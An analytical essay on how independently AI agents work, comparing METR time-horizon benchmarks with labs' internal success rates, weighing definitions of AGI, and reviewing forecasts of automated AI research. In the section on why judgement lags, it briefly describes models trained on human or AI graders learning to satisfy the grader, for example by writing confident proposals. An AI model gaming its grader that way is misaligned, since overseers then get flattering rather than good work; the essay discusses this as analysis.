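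Even a reliable measurement of a twofold speedup would reveal little about how independently the agents work. A team could double its speed because each researcher has an assistant that needs correcting every twenty minutes, or because agents complete whole projects overnight. The resulting models' benchmark scores would look the same in both cases. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027. This implies that people still led it in the autumn of 2026.

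### Benchmarks and daily work

OpenAI's success rates are more useful for measuring independence, and they are clearly lower than METR's results suggest. The third row of this table shows the success rates predicted by METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. The last row keeps the same slope but assumes a horizon of 40 hours, roughly what the leading models had reached in tests by November.

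| | 3-hour tasks | 6-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, March (2–4 and 4–8 hours) | 23% | 13% |
| OpenAI's agents, October (2–4 and 4–8 hours) | 46% | 35% |
| METR's curve for Opus 4.6 | 70% | 60% |
| The same curve with a 40-hour horizon | 82% | 76% |

The same formula can turn OpenAI's rates into rough time horizons. The October figures give a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 20 minutes, which is a fifth of Opus 4.6's and a seventeenth of a working week. Doubling a task's length, though, lowers the odds of success by about 37% at OpenAI, close to the 34% on METR's curve. OpenAI's tasks therefore behave much like METR tasks that take several times as long.

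| Rough horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The 80% figures are less certain because they extend the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. But whether agents seem to be improving quickly at real work could depend on which success rate the reader chooses.

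Naam bases his argument on the 80% rate. He compares the task horizons that OpenAI and Google report for work inside the companies with the horizons that the same models should have on METR's tasks, estimated from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Google's internal horizon comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a technical description published with the model.

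For the strongest models available on 1 September, the same method gives a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict, so the gap is widening. He thinks that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to score them, and that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate how soon AI will do long projects alone.

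Naam's point about messy work is sound, and METR has made it too. But the gap is about four times as large when the comparison uses the strongest models instead of the ones the companies reported on. The 26.7 hours is also an extrapolation. METR measured an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6, roughly six times OpenAI's internal figure. Naam acknowledges criticism of his use of the index, and his argument is stronger against people who extend METR's trend far into the future than against METR's measurements.

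METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who already know the code, a task OpenAI counts as three hours might take METR's testers eight. The Opus 4.6 curve predicts 56% success at eight hours, which is much closer to OpenAI's 46% than the 70% it predicts at three hours.

Missing context probably explains some of the rest. METR's instructions are complete, whereas a researcher may type "rerun this with the new data" and forget that there are two new datasets. The agent then has to ask, guess or wait for a correction. Users interrupted Claude Code most often to supply missing context or a correction.

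OpenAI's measure is also stricter than METR's, because a task doesn't count as an unassisted success if a person steps in. If agents complete 60 of 100 tasks but people intervene in 33 of those 60, the unassisted success rate is 27%. Agents would have completed some of those 33 without help, for example where an impatient researcher made a correction the agent was about to make. Nobody can interrupt an agent on METR's tasks, so it has the chance to recover from its mistakes.

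Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to find the bug that makes a model perform badly when there is no bug. Impossible tasks shorten the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks. On the Opus 4.6 curve, this would cut the 80% horizon from 70 minutes to about 7 minutes, but the 50% horizon only from 12 hours to 6.6 hours. A modest number of impossible tasks could therefore produce much of Naam's gap, even if agents did the others as well as METR's curve predicts. They wouldn't explain all of OpenAI's results, since the curve would still predict 59% success at three hours and 51% at six.

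These explanations make the benchmarks look less wrong, but they give employers little reassurance. Real requests leave out information and are sometimes impossible, and an agent working independently has to notice this and say so.

Naam also considers whether Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did equally well on the work of Epoch's staff, so a very large lead seems unlikely, at least among released models. But Anthropic has not published success rates for its internal work as detailed as OpenAI's, and Naam calls on it to do so.

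## What separates independent agents from general intelligence

Autonomy and generality are different properties, and a system can gain a lot of one without the other. A thermostat can run a heating system for twenty years without human help, but it can't do anything else. A chatbot that can discuss both tax law and Greek grammar is far more general, yet it only responds when prompted. In coding agents the two properties have grown together, but whether every increase in the time horizon is an equal step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends partly on what AGI means.

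### Four definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because the definition requires autonomy, a model that gave better legal advice than any lawyer but needed a paralegal to correct it every ten minutes would not qualify. Taken literally, the definition also covers physical work such as nursing and bricklaying. The agents of late 2026 do not meet it. In July, the best one completed about 16% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and in October OpenAI's own agents finished about a third of their four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help.

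*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates autonomy separately from general intelligence. The researchers grade general intelligence by how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. An "Emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, and they placed the ChatGPT of 2023 at this level. A "Competent" AGI is at least as good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. The grade depends on what a system can do, not on how people use it, so a model that was never released could be an AGI.

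By late 2026, the leading models can reasonably be rated "Competent" on self-contained tasks that take an hour or two, but that rating is much harder to justify for jobs that people learn over months. In November, none of six leading models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as efficiency in acquiring new skills. If two people pass the same Italian exam, one after three months of evening classes and the other after ten years in Rome, the evening student has shown more talent for languages. In simplified form, Chollet's measure for a single task is:

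intelligence = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond anything the learner has met. Priors are what the learner knew from the start, and experience is the practice it needed. The full measure is an average over many tasks.

With a harness that preserves its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, usually in fewer actions than people need. It therefore learned efficiently within each game. But Chollet's formula for intelligence also counts the model's training, which included far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and possibly a lot of practice on similar games. Outsiders don't know how much, so they can't tell from the scores how efficiently the model learns overall.

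*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to have the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. It gives equal weight to ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from over a century of test results. A system that passes all the tests scores 100% and counts as an AGI.

| Ability (10 points each) | An example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
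|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens to a bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and composing a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Inferring an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answering questions about a long video | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Sticking to a user's corrections over time | 0 | 0 |
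| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without making any up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Noticing what is missing from a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Keeping to a musical beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading quickly with full comprehension | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These scores are now out of date. GPT-6 Astra would very probably do better, for instance at inferring unstated rules, which is a large part of playing an ARC-AGI-3 game. Memory storage has changed less. A model's weights still normally stay fixed while people use it, so without a harness GPT-6 Astra would probably score close to zero again. With a harness that keeps notes, it could pass some of the tests, such as sticking to a user's corrections. Up to ten points therefore depend on whether a file of notes counts as the system's own memory.

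*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, points out that autonomy is not among the ten abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues. It adds that they leave open whether a system only needs to perform when prompted. If so, a system could score 100% even if it never acts without a prompt.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting each ability equally. A system gains nine points for scoring 90% on speed and loses only ten for having no lasting memory. Reynolds doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent, and regards huge context windows and external retrieval as ways of faking persistence.

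*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) starts from a similar observation about people, in whom an extreme weakness in one ability usually causes serious trouble overall. Its remedy is to replace the ordinary average with a family of averages:

AGI(p) = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

The ten scores, written as fractions, are x₁ to x₁₀, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p = 1, the total is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. With p = 0.5, it gets 49%. As p approaches 0, a single zero among the ten scores brings the total down to 0. GPT-5 could therefore be rated more than halfway to AGI or nowhere near it, depending on how much one missing ability counts.

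### Judgement without an answer key

Working alone at most jobs takes more than the ten abilities. It also requires deciding what is worth doing and whether a result is good enough, often when no program can check it. For METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues included AI research tasks that require this kind of judgment.

In one of them, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. A good design measures an ability that matters, uses tasks that a model can't pass by a shortcut, and costs a reasonable amount to run. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, writes that METR's staff considered none of the AI designs useful. It also writes that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

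Both can be true if a design can meet the bar without being good enough for METR to adopt. Models would then have improved a good deal in a year while still producing nothing their judges want. But METR's staff know exactly what they need, and they might turn down most designs from capable outsiders too. Without a comparable score for human designs, it is hard to interpret the fact that they wanted none of the models' designs.

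In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The arguments probably came from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a collection that METR (2026) had used in September to test Opus 5.5. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents the collection, which is based on the idea that people who will never agree on whether utilitarianism is right can often agree on whether a particular objection to it is any good. It contains 951 critiques of 442 positions, on subjects from voting systems to the philosophy of mind. Models wrote about half of the critiques. Human experts rated each one from 0 to 1 for overall quality and on six narrower points, including how central the issue it attacks is and how successful the attack is.

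One of the positions is an attempt to derive a moral "ought" from plain facts. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique of it is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and anyone can report a belief without sharing it. The moral claim is in the second premise, since calling all her beliefs true means endorsing her view on whom Bertie should marry. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave it 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness, on the grounds that the argument was "a well-known fallacy".

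A model is scored on how far its ratings are from a human expert's. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) sets out a version of the scoring in which the overall rating normally counts for half, centrality multiplied by strength for a fifth, and clarity, correctness and two other criteria for the rest. If Opus 4 also rated the objection 0.9 overall, its loss on this item would be about 0.73, on a scale from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1 (the worst possible).

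The collection is harder for AI than a random sample of arguments would be, because Cooper and colleagues deliberately added critiques on which their best AI judges disagreed. But the long critiques the researchers wrote themselves are nearly always strong, so a model can gain points by recognising their style. The human ratings are partly subjective, and Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, while the other experts rated far fewer. Still, four experts rated one objection to approval voting between 0.27 and 0.35 overall, which is close agreement for a philosophical question.

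Earlier tests by METR found a similar weakness in research. In June METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. In September, before finishing its closer study of Anthropic, METR (2026) observed that the later Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

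### Why judgement might lag

One explanation is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can quickly check each attempt. A choice of research direction may take six months to produce a result, and even then it may be unclear whether the idea was bad or the team was unlucky. Human or AI graders can judge the choice sooner, but the model then learns to satisfy the grader, for example by writing confident proposals if graders prefer them.

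Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers some support for this explanation. It found an acceleration on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers have concentrated their training. It found none on WeirdML V2, a machine learning benchmark on which models work without external tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not focused recent training on that set-up, but Epoch also had too little early data to be sure of detecting a change.

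Another explanation is that deployed models don't retain what they learn from their work. An experienced editor has seen hundreds of articles succeed or fail and could not write down everything she learned from them. An employee who reads and writes 20,000 words a day would get through 4.6 million words in 230 working days. That is roughly 6 million tokens, about six times what the leading models can read at once, so an agent with the same workload would have to leave most of it out of its context window.

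The obvious remedy is to keep training the model on its daily work, which researchers call continual learning. This is difficult because the same weights store old and new skills. Training on a law firm's contracts may make a model better at those contracts and worse at arithmetic, which is what "catastrophic forgetting" originally meant. Developers can mix old material into the new training, but that makes each update more expensive. They also serve many customers with one model, so something it learned from one firm's files might appear in a competitor's session. Each updated model would also need new safety tests.

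Most agents rely on notes rather than lasting changes to their weights, and the results in 2026 were mixed. Stored lessons helped some models in Li, Yang and colleagues' experiments, but practice hardly helped in Epoch's board-game test. Neither study changed the models' weights, so the results show the limits of notes but not how much lasting changes to the weights would help.

Models show poor judgement even on some short tasks that need no memory of earlier work, and a lack of clear feedback in training seems to explain this better than a lack of lasting memory. Rating a short critique takes a person 5 to 15 minutes and everything relevant fits on a page, yet models do worse than people. Letting models reason for longer did not usually improve their ratings in Cooper and colleagues' experiments, though these used older models. Fable 5.1 drew its cluttered chart for Epoch even though plenty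 of examples of the house style were available. Memory probably matters more in long jobs, where much of the necessary knowledge comes from the job itself.

### Forecasts of automated research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI systems to overcome these weaknesses soon. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They later raised this to about 75%.

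The group's first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

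By August the forecasters who had relied most on METR's chart were less sure that time horizons were the right measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, so even a system with a very long horizon might not be able to replace a programmer. They added estimates based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up those companies' programmers.

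Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply changed their forecast on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they expect AI to reach the level of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. At that level, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

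The main reason was METR's assessment that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speedup that large by November a chance of less than 4%. They then estimated the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

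| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growing benefit of each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
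| Their full model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The similar dates support each other less than they seem to, because several of the methods rely on METR's report or on other data from Anthropic. The simple extrapolations also leave out any further acceleration from automation, which would make the dates earlier. The full model includes this acceleration, but its date becomes later when the runs also have to match a speedup of 1.2 in May. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warn of possible modelling errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion.

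Much depends on research taste, roughly the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. In the median run behind the February date, the AI systems of September 2026 already have the taste of a median researcher. METR's judgement tasks give little support for that. Opus 5.5, released that month, was only borderline at designing tests, and the twofold speedup applied to well-specified tasks. Unreleased models may have better taste, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

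Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. A simple example shows how many speedups can fit into a year. Suppose research now runs at twice its old speed, and the speed doubles again each time researchers complete what used to be a year's worth of progress. The next year's worth takes 6 months, the one after it 3 months, then 6 weeks, and the total never exceeds 12 months, however many follow.

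Progress compounds this way only if research doesn't get harder at the same rate. If every old year of progress takes twice as much research as the one before, the doubled speed only offsets the added difficulty, and each one still takes 6 months. Mowshowitz thinks compounding is more likely because METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But he notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take this finding largely on trust. He allows that the estimates could be wrong, a bottleneck could still appear, or companies could choose to stop.

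Recent experience favours the people who expect fast progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated AI most. Experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Anyone who read the leaders' "six months" as 6 to 18 months would have done well. This is a good reason not to dismiss a forecast just because it sounds extreme, but it doesn't show that progress on measurable tasks will carry over to judgement.

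Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is about to join the University of California, Berkeley, expects open-ended work to remain harder. He told MIT Technology Review that the models' results on METR's judgement tasks did not surprise him, and that a fuller understanding will take much more work. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which he wrote with Arvind Narayanan, argued that a new ability takes a long time to become a dependable product, and longer still to change how organisations work. On this view, even a model that passed every benchmark would still have to be proven in real jobs, where mistakes have serious consequences and learning from them takes time. Naam reaches a similar conclusion because agents inside OpenAI and Google reliably complete only much shorter tasks.

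Test design improved from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it in a year, which counts against the view that judgement has stalled. But that is too little evidence to extrapolate from, and Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain hard to establish trends on such tasks. Forecasters on both sides therefore have to guess how fast judgement will improve, whereas they can easily chart progress in programming.

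### What the mathematical discoveries show

Cooper and colleagues contrast philosophical questions with mathematical ones, which have an accepted way to settle the answer. AI's discoveries in mathematics show how far it can go in a field with clear standards of proof, but how relevant they are to general intelligence depends on what the AI had to decide for itself.

In the attack on the signature method HAWK, the human researcher mostly helped the agents organise their work, so the agents had to judge which mathematical ideas deserved more time. This is evidence against a strong version of the sceptical view, that AI can only carry out steps somebody has already specified. It also suggests that a model can develop judgement without anyone grading each choice, at least where good choices lead to results that a program can check.

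But a person had chosen the target, and everyone knew what a successful attack would look like. In the work on a weakened version of AES, Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack, but a person had to insist that a better one was worth looking for.

Such discoveries also count for little under most definitions of AGI. GPT-5 already had the maximum score for mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale in 2025, so solving a famous open problem would not raise its score. Morris and colleagues rate systems that excel in one narrow field separately from general ones. Under OpenAI's charter, mathematics matters only as a small part of the economy. A discovery could count for more under Chollet's definition, but only if the model had needed little training in mathematics to make it.

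Some AI research, like mathematics, produces results that can be checked exactly. The NanoGPT speedrun, for example, is a competition to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Mythos 5.2's strong performance on METR's version of it was a main reason for METR's high opinion of the model. Other research, such as deciding what a safety test should measure, has no exact score. AI could therefore speed up much of AI research while remaining poor at the rest. But a company that dismissed all its human researchers would need AI with good judgement in both kinds of work, so a Superhuman AI Researcher requires more than the discoveries of 2026 have demonstrated. Stronger evidence of that judgement would be a new mathematical question that an AI system posed unprompted and that mathematicians then chose to spend years on.
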